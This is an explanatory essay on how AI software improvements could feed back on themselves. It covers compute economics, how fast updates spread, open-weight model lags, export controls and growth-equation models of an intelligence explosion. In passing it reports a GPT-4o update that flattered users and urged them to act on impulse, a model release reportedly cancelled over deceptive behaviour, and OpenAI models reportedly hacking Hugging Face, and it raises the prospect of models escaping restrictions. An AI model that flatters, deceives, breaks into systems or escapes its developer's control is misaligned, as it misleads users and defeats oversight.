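One feedback loop already brings in more chips without AI that designs them or robots that make them. AI companies sell access to their models, spend the revenue on chips, train better models and attract more customers. OpenAI described this "flywheel" when it announced Jalapeño. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in The Straits Times, expects Google's sales of its TPU chips and related products to rise from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028.

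*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes the money loop in its models because higher output can pay for more compute and data, which may relieve bottlenecks in software research. A software intelligence explosion excludes this loop by definition, since the stock of chips stays fixed. In reality the software and money loops would run at the same time, though the need for factories would delay the money loop. The money loop also depends on customers and investors, and by November 2026 worries about a slowdown in AI spending had already pushed down technology shares.

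*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the loops in one economic model. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5% led within six years to a singularity, the point where growth in the model's equations becomes infinite.

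This result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation advanced fast enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved, so the six years are not a forecast from today. Ord also argues that singularities are harder to reach than recent economics-inspired models suggest, and finds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Still, the simulation makes Erdil and Barnett's view and the software view look less opposed, because automation elsewhere in the economy adds to what software research can achieve.

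### Starting first and running away

Digital work, automatic checking, data and short delays affect when the software loop starts and how fast it runs. But whether it accelerates depends mostly on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. One can therefore expect AI to automate software research years before chip production and still expect progress to slow down afterwards.

In Forethought's gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops together are too weak to accelerate progress, so an explosion begins only once AI and robots also build the chips. It starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 and becomes extremely fast later. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, then slows, and the chip loops take over after a delay. In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more,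 and the resulting AI is capable enough to shorten the delays in chip design and factory construction.

These scenarios would put different people in control. The owners of existing chips and algorithms, most of them in the United States, would control a software explosion, and a single company might pull far ahead. If progress also needed better chips, these owners would depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress needed vast numbers of new factories, China and the Gulf states could become important too, because they can expand their industry quickly.

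## How quickly can a software improvement reach the world?

If an improvement needs no retraining, an AI company can deploy it on all of its chips within hours or days. An improvement that needs a new model takes months, mostly for training and testing. Rival developers tend to catch up several months later, and organisations that use AI can take years to change how they work. A software intelligence explosion only requires improvements to spread within one company, but most of AI's effects on society also depend on the slower spread to other developers and organisations.

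### Cheap copies and installed chips

A trained model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits (100 billion bits) a second can move it in 80 seconds. Real models are about this size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). The same link would carry it in about two minutes.

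If every data centre that has the file sends it to one new data centre every 80 seconds, the number of copies doubles each time, and a thousand data centres have the model in a little over 13 minutes. In practice it takes longer, because links carry other traffic and servers have to load the parameters into the chips' memory. But even if it took a hundred times as long, it would be finished within a day, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model.

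Once the software arrives, it improves chips that are already installed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips have the capacity of more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 2026 and says these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. The newsletter *Weekly* reports that in July 2026 the New York Times put the number of AI chips in data centres at about 20 million and expected it to double roughly every nine months. The 15 million and 20 million figures are not directly comparable, because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s.

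A software change that gets 10% more work out of every chip raises total output by 10% as soon as everyone installs it. That is like adding 1.5 million H100s without needing another gigawatt of power. A new chip design that does 10% more work than the old one helps only as factories produce it. With the stock of chips doubling every nine months, chips made in the first month would be about 7% of the total, so the better design would have raised output by 0.7%. After nine months, the new chips would be half of the total and the gain would be 5%.

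No improvement reaches all of the world's chips at once, though. Epoch AI's total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and a kernel for one company's chips usually won't run on another's. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips can take time to install, so its total also includes some that are not yet running. A company may also keep an improvement to itself. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, for example, saves computing resources only for Google.

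Who owns the chips matters less, because a company can change the software on rented chips as easily as on its own. Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

One provider can also reach a large part of the world's population. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. The models run in data centres, so users don't have to install anything when OpenAI changes one. A phone maker would have to sell 1.2 billion phones to give the same people a better chip.

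### From a new algorithm to its users

Copying is only one step, and usually one of the shortest. For an improvement that needs a new model, the whole path looks roughly like this:

| Step | What the company does | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Tries the idea on small models | Hours to weeks |
| Train | Builds a model that uses it | About 3 months for a leading model, less for fine-tuning |
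| Evaluate | Checks the model's abilities, behaviour and safety | Days to weeks |
| Copy | Sends the parameters to data centres | Minutes to hours |
| Shift traffic | Moves users from the old model to the new one | About a day |

The training time comes from Forethought, and the last figure is how long OpenAI took with an update in April 2025. The others are rough estimates, since companies rarely publish these times.

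OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluated new versions of its models at the time. OpenAI tested each model with questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and expert staff spent time talking to it. Safety tests included checking how it answered questions about suicide. OpenAI also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Faster networks don't shorten any of these steps. AI can run and mark many of the tests, but a trial with users has to wait for people to use the product.

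Some improvements skip most of the steps before release because they work with existing models. Engineers can check the output of a faster kernel, then load the kernel onto servers already running those models. They can do the same with a better rule for scheduling work or a better tool for the model to use. A company can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the change takes effect as soon as servers start using the new text.

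Other changes need some training but not a full run. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, it started with an already pretrained network and repeated only the later phases of training.

A new architecture or a better set of pretraining data normally requires training a new model from scratch, which limits the argument from installed chips. If AI researchers discover a training method that is twice as efficient, they can use it on their training chips as soon as the next run starts, but the chips that serve customers keep running the old model for months. A kernel that makes inference 10% cheaper is a much smaller discovery, but it could help those customers the same week.

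### GPT-4o and CrowdStrike

Two faulty updates show how fast software can spread, and how differently companies can recover from a mistake.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them would have used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it.

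The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

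Evaluation did not stop the release. The model's test scores looked good and the small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reactions.

On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The update had taken about a day to reach everyone and took about as long to remove. OpenAI spent most of the time in between finding out that something was wrong.

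A faulty CrowdStrike update spread even faster, though it had nothing to do with language models. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and regularly receives new files describing threats to look for. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent out a file that made Windows crash, and it withdrew the file at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file reached about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), or more than 100,000 a minute. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

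CrowdStrike had a slower, safer process for new versions of its program. It tried them on its own computers, then on early adopters' computers, before offering them to everyone. The threat files did not go through these stages. An automatic checker approved them, and this time the checker had a bug.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many customers recovered within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash. OpenAI could recover faster because GPT-4o ran in data centres under its control, while CrowdStrike's file was on millions of other people's machines, which would not start properly.

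CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages from then on. Staging slows updates only a little. A company that sends an update to 1% of machines, waits a day, sends it to 10%, waits another day and then sends it to the rest needs about two days instead of an hour. If the improvement took three months to train, two more days hardly matter. They would matter more for a kernel or a prompt, which needs no training.

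### How rivals get hold of an improvement

Only a company that already has a software improvement can copy it quickly. A rival first has to learn the idea, obtain the model's parameters or imitate the model's behaviour.

Many algorithmic ideas can be stated briefly. DeepMind's 2022 rule for dividing a compute budget fits in a sentence, and once DeepMind published it, any developer could use it in the next training run. The leading companies now keep more of their work secret. Anthropic removed estimates of its algorithmic progress from METR's public report. But such secrets are hard to keep because researchers change jobs and talk to each other. Parameters are easier to guard because security staff can watch for a terabyte of data being transferred out of the company.

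A rival can also learn something just from seeing that an approach works. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* recounts. DeepSeek made the parameters public, and many other Chinese companies followed with open-weight models. Withholding the training details therefore gave OpenAI only a short lead, though four months may understate how long imitation takes, because DeepSeek may already have been working on similar methods.

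In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them. If those makers had discovered a way to train twice as efficiently, distillation would not reveal it. A company that relies on distillation can therefore follow the leader fairly closely and still be unable to overtake it.

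Many people believe distillation explains much of the recent progress of Chinese AI, though several of China's leading developers deny it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. Companies also hide their models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so that copiers can train only on the answers. The reasoning is often more useful for training.

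### How far behind are open-weight models?

The progress of open-weight models gives a rough measure of how fast all these routes work together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each major open-weight model became available with the earlier date on which a public closed model (one that people can use only through its owner's service) first matched or beat its score. It uses a single index of scores for the whole period from May 2024 to December 2026. Most of the major open-weight models it lists were about two to six months behind at release.

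Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Lags measured on the day of release therefore understate the average lag of open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other methods give similar or longer lags. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, based its estimate on METR's time horizons, as Tom's Hardware reported in September. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

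| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, same date | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Time horizons, data to September 1, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
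| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or accidentally include those questions in its training data. So the lag in useful ability may be longer than most figures in the table.

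The lag also has causes other than the speed at which algorithms spread. Open-weight developers often have fewer chips, and a company can delay publishing a finished model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its parameters has been getting longer. Meta published Llama 2 the day it was announced but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1. According to RedMonk, safety reviews used to be the main reason for the delays, but commercial considerations are becoming more important.

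Even when the parameters are public, few people can run the largest models themselves. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips, though a version of the software for running it needs only eight of Nvidia's newest. Most users of such models pay a company to run them. Open models still lower prices for people who never download one. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla credits open models with much of that fall.

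### Export rules and a widening gap

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have got around this partly by renting chips in other Asian countries, and in 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules on these rentals. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips. Tom's Hardware reported in November that these rules and the defences against distillation could together increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

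Raschka's figure of 93 days shows no such increase yet, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, too soon for the newest restrictions to have affected it much.

An algorithm can still reach China despite restrictions on chips, but the restrictions limit what a company there can do with it, since a better way to train a very large model is of little use without the chips to train one. They can also make low-level improvements harder to share. DeepSeek is moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and must adapt its code to a different system, so a kernel tuned for Nvidia's chips would not help it much.

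Some American policymakers want a larger lead so that US companies could slow down without falling behind. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that several people in Washington told her they favoured stricter export controls and measures against distillation for this reason. None had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough.

The same lead in months is also a larger gap in efficiency when software improves faster. At Tadepalli's pooled rate of 2.5-fold a year, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as that of a developer four months behind. If the leader's software doubled in efficiency every month, which is the faster end of what Eth and Davidson expect from full automation, a four-month lag would mean a 16-fold difference. The lag might shrink, because followers would have AI researchers too. But their AI researchers would be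 worse than the leader's, and the same number of chips would run fewer of them. Current data can't show which effect would be stronger.

### Use inside the company

An AI company can use a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The models behind Anthropic's October staff polls and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts were internal. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

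Raschka's comparison starts from a closed model's public release, so it leaves out any time the company had the model before then. If a company works with a model for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the company has the ability five months before everyone else.

Use inside the company is also the only kind of spread that the software feedback loop needs, because an improvement has to reach only the next training run and the AI systems that do the research. Suppose a company is running 100,000 AI researchers, and one of them finds a kernel that lets the same chips run 10% more copies. The company can have 110,000 researchers a day or two later without telling anyone outside. The loop depends on how much compute a company gives to research and training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) now estimates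 this separately from inference for five leading developers.

Customers can still help the loop, because their ratings can serve as training data, though with mixed results in the case of GPT-4o.

Internal use also involves delays. A new model that can edit a company's code and start experiments could do a lot of damage, so the company has good reason to test it first. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. But a company can skip or shorten steps meant for customers, such as a user trial.

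### Slow change in the rest of the economy

Outside AI companies, a better model often takes time to have an effect after people get access to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They don't regard this limit as permanent, and they ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier work by two of the three, argues that in areas where mistakes are dangerous,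 use of AI lags decades behind what the technology can do.

Mozilla's figures on open models show a mild version of the same problem. Mozilla estimates that the best open models were only 3.3 percentage points behind closed models on leading benchmarks in July 2026, and they are often much cheaper. Yet 73% of large companies had adopted closed models, compared with 57% for open ones. A company that runs its own model has to handle the servers, security, updates and legal compliance, and many would rather pay someone else to do it.

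A chatbot can gain users quickly even if hospitals are slow to change how they work. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. People can try a chatbot without asking a regulator or changing how their colleagues work, but a hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses has to decide who checks them, who is responsible for errors and what its doctors should do instead.

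People who expect very rapid change reply that a superintelligent AI would find ways around such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply ignores how much depends on organisations and laws. The disagreement is partly about how much power people would give to AI systems. An AI could design a much faster drug trial, but the trial would still need a regulator's approval and patients willing to volunteer.

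The slow-adoption argument is weakest for AI companies. They build the tools, employ people who know how to use them and can change their own procedures without outside approval. OpenAI's researchers, for example, greatly increased their use of AI agents within a few months in 2026, faster than most hospitals or banks could.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI agents may not be able to do open-ended research, and this objection does apply to the loop. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected leading agents' papers. Like Naam, they see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the loop could be slow even in a company that adopts every new model the day it finishes training.

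Some effects on society don't depend on adoption. According to Engadget, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The hack didn't require Hugging Face to adopt anything. While a model that is good at diagnosing cancer saves lives only after hospitals start to use it, one that is good at breaking into computers becomes dangerous once a single hostile user has it or it escapes its developer's restrictions.

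## When does a speed-up become self-sustaining?

Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If efficiency less than doubles, AI keeps improving, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson model this with one number, r. Tadepalli's newer model needs two because it does not assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one.

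### One AI researcher and its papers

Forethought's toy example starts with a data centre that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. In this example, each researcher needs less computing power as software improves, but doesn't get smarter.

Each doubling of efficiency needs more papers than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The table compares a case where the number of papers needed triples with each doubling with one where it grows by 50%.

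| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, if tripling | Months | Papers needed, if growing by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| Tenth | 512 | 39,366 | 77 | 77 | 0.15 |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency triples while the staff doubles, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If the first takes two months, ten doublings take almost 19 years. If the number of papers needed grows by half instead, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and the total time is 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. The first ten doublings take about seven and a half months, and the infinitely many that follow take about two weeks in total.

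Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone does not rule out an explosion. An explosion depends on whether the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

### The growth equation

Most models of the software loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study economic growth. Tadepalli writes it as

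dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort and lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

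The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve software at half the previous rate once it is four times as efficient. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chan and colleagues summarise the evidence that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some easy gains. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from training data only once.

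According to the equation, a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. Growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that efficiency must double λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is r:

r = λ/β

Researchers can estimate r from historical data, before AI has automated anything. If research effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every six months, r is 2. Published estimates for AI and related fields fall on both sides of 1.

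### The threshold at r = 1

After full automation, the efficiency of the software determines how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, so R = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant.

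The equation also shows how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Forethought's examples ignore duplicated effort, so λ = 1 and β = 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The first doubling in the table takes one month.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First five doublings, in days |
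|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2× | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.26× | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

In the toy example, r is about 0.63 when the number of papers triples and about 1.7 when it grows by half.

Duplicated effort, which lowers λ, can make the acceleration much gentler, but r alone determines whether progress would accelerate. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last when λ is 1, but only 21% less when λ is 0.5.

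All of this assumes that each doubling of total research produces the same number of doublings in efficiency. Forethought argues for this on theoretical grounds: a new idea tends to improve software by some percentage, while the difficulty of finding ideas varies over many orders of magnitude. It also cites technologies such as solar panels and transistors, whose cost has fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of total production, but that evidence concerns production more than research. Forethought calls most of its support for the formula speculative or indirect, and says a mistake here could overturn its analysis.

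### What the infinity means

If r stays above 1, the equation predicts that A reaches infinity on a definite date, as it does after eight months in the toy example. The equation must therefore stop holding before that date. In the toy example, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, far too little time to train and test a leading model.

The equation reaches infinity only because nothing in it slows progress down. If r is constant and above 1, any limit has to come from something the equation leaves out, such as the time needed for training. But r could fall as the software approaches the best that the chips can support.

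*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore suggests that acceleration could come as a "growth spurt". AI will probably be better at improving some parts of AI systems than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. For instance, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The loop could accelerate while AI makes these improvements, then slow down when progress depends on parts that AI is worse at improving.

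Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In the table's first row, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year, even though progress slows throughout.

### The first jump in research labour

The growth equation describes what happens after AI takes over the research. But replacing human researchers with AI could itself greatly increase the amount of research labour, because the chips used to train a model can run many copies of it.

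Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, while generating a token takes about two. The compute that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens could therefore generate about 90 trillion. If training took 100 days, the same chips could generate about 10 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model generates ten words (about 13 tokens) a second, that is enough to run about 800,000 copies. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so the real number would be lower, but this rough estimate is consistent with Forethought's figure of hundreds of thousands.

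The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes proportionally more computing power both to train and to run. Training a model on ten times as much text in the same 100 days would require more chips, which could then run ten times as many copies. Forethought expected growing training runs to raise the number of copies to many millions within a few years, and thought that the first systems able to automate AI research would together match millions of top human researchers. It estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research, few of them on the most advanced systems.

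Forethought cautions that early systems might need thousands of times as much thinking as a human expert, which could cancel most of this advantage at first. Reducing the amount of thinking needed a thousandfold would take about ten doublings of efficiency. That is five years at one doubling every six months, or ten months at one doubling a month.

Forethought gives two reasons why the start might be faster than that. By the time AI can just about do the hardest research tasks, it will probably be much better than people at many of the others. People could also concentrate on whatever AI does worst. If AI handled 95% of the tasks, the same staff could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

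Research speeds up by a smaller factor than labour grows. Forethought guesses that the doubling time after full automation would be one or two months, which is only a three- to sixfold speed-up from orders of magnitude more labour. If labour grew a thousandfold and nothing else held research back, a sixfold speed-up would imply a λ of only about 0.26. With that λ and an r of 3, each later doubling would take 11% less time than the last, rather than 37%. Forethought's guess of a modest initial speed-up therefore doesn't fit well with the steep acceleration in its examples, unless the initial speed-up is limited by an obstacle that later progress removes.

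Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, so more labour would matter. The slowdown is plausible, but losing nine tenths of a team could hurt progress more than adding nine more teams would help. The remaining researchers would have to drop important work, while the new teams might mostly get the less promising ideas.

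According to the same group, if efficiency kept improving at its current pace, full automation would let the automated workforce grow 100-fold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### Before full automation

Today's AI speeds up research, but people still do much of the work, so doubling the efficiency of AI software does not double total research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends the condition to this case. In simplified form, progress sustains its own acceleration if

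r × (doublings of research effort per doubling of AI efficiency) > 1

In Eth and Davidson's model, the second number is 1 after full automation, so the condition is just r > 1. Suppose instead that r is 1.5 and doubling AI efficiency raises total research effort by 20%, which is about a quarter of a doubling. The product is then about 0.4, so AI would speed up research, but progress would slow again if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

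The second number should rise as AI takes over more of the work, so a loop that is too weak today could cross the threshold later. By the paper's rough calculation, the current loop is below the threshold but getting stronger.

For the loop to continue, AI only has to get better at the skills used in AI research. The paper points out that algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy did not. This could happen if AI became superhuman at optimising code but lacked the data to become much better at other jobs. AI research would still accelerate, but ordinary businesses might barely notice.

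### Why Tadepalli's model needs two conditions

The equation with a single r adds up all research effort, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as the equation implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same problem arises with a million copies of an AI that cannot do an essential part of the job.

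Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. "Capability" means the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" means how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Research needs all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one task can substitute for another.

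If σ is 0.5, the formula is fairly simple:

research output = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in equivalent human researchers. The formula applies when there is enough AI labour for people to leave the automated tasks to it. When there is less AI labour than that, people also work on those tasks, and output is L + X.

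The table shows the output of a company with 1,000 human researchers, which would be 1,000 without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with AI labour equal to 10,000 people | Output with AI labour equal to 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 93,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 926,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises output by only 10%. People can put twice as much effort into the remaining tasks, but those tasks soon limit output. Economists call this a Baumol effect: as some tasks become very cheap, the ones that do not improve come to dominate the total cost. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise output above L/(1 − α)², which is 4,000 here, so efficiency alone cannot keep progress accelerating.

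Improving capability alone fails to sustain a speed-up for a different reason. With AI labour equal to 10,000 people, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. Output can never exceed what the available labour, equal to 11,000 researchers, can produce. A fixed workforce also makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add more AI researchers.

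Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires each doubling of total research to do two things:

- It must more than double the amount of AI labour that the chips supply. This is the old condition r > 1, applied to the efficiency of inference.
- It must also more than double the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling doubles when the share of human-only tasks falls by about 29%, for example from 10% to 7.1%.

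In the long run, the weaker of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely to fall short.

In this model, the share of tasks left to people never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. This makes the model easier to test than one that starts from full automation, because companies can already measure how quickly AI is taking over their research tasks. If AI did take over every task, the ceiling would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in Eth and Davidson's model.

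The model only partly solves the problem of Radford and the students, because within a single task it still treats better work as equivalent to more work. If AI became better than any human at choosing research directions, the model would count that as an efficiency gain on one task. It therefore leaves out the possibility that superhuman judgement would transform research as a whole.

It also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Experiments need compute too, and Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the condition for an explosion is much harder to meet if extra research labour is a poor substitute for experimental compute.

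## Are the returns to software research high enough?

Nobody knows yet. After full automation, progress accelerates only if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Published central estimates of this number of doublings, called r, run from 0.83 to 1.89. Most are a little above 1, with error ranges that extend well below it. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, largely because he expects much less from additional AI labour.

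### Dividing one growth rate by another

Researchers estimate r by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in research effort. They don't need to measure duplicated work or the loss of easy ideas separately, because both slowed past efficiency growth and are therefore already reflected in the estimate.

Eth and Davidson's paper for Forethought compared efficiency doubling times across several fields, which ranged from 25 days for a program that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for training image-recognition networks. For language models, they had one estimate of about 8 months, which leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and another of about 4 months, which includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose the midpoint, 6 months, and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers. Tadepalli lists their range for r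 as 1 to 4, before any adjustment for a fixed stock of chips.

Algorithms outside AI have generally improved much less than AI software has so far. In one analysis, close to half of algorithm families had seen essentially no efficiency gains on large problems over several decades, which shows that research doesn't always produce improvements.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, lowers the historical figure because a growing AI workforce would have to share the same compute for experiments, but also raises it because AI researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous. The adjusted figure ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

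Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, after the initial jump from full automation. This estimate follows directly from the range, because their simulation treats equal percentage steps between 0.4 and 3.6 as equally likely, and 58% of those steps are above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the judgement used to set the two endpoints.

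Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published two more estimates, one for language models and one for computer vision, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The lowest central estimate is for computer chess and comes from a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho. The table uses Tadepalli's compilation.

| Source | Field | Method | Central r | Range |
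|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | Statistical estimate from past progress | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, for Forethought | Several | Efficiency doubling times against growth in researchers | | 1–4 |
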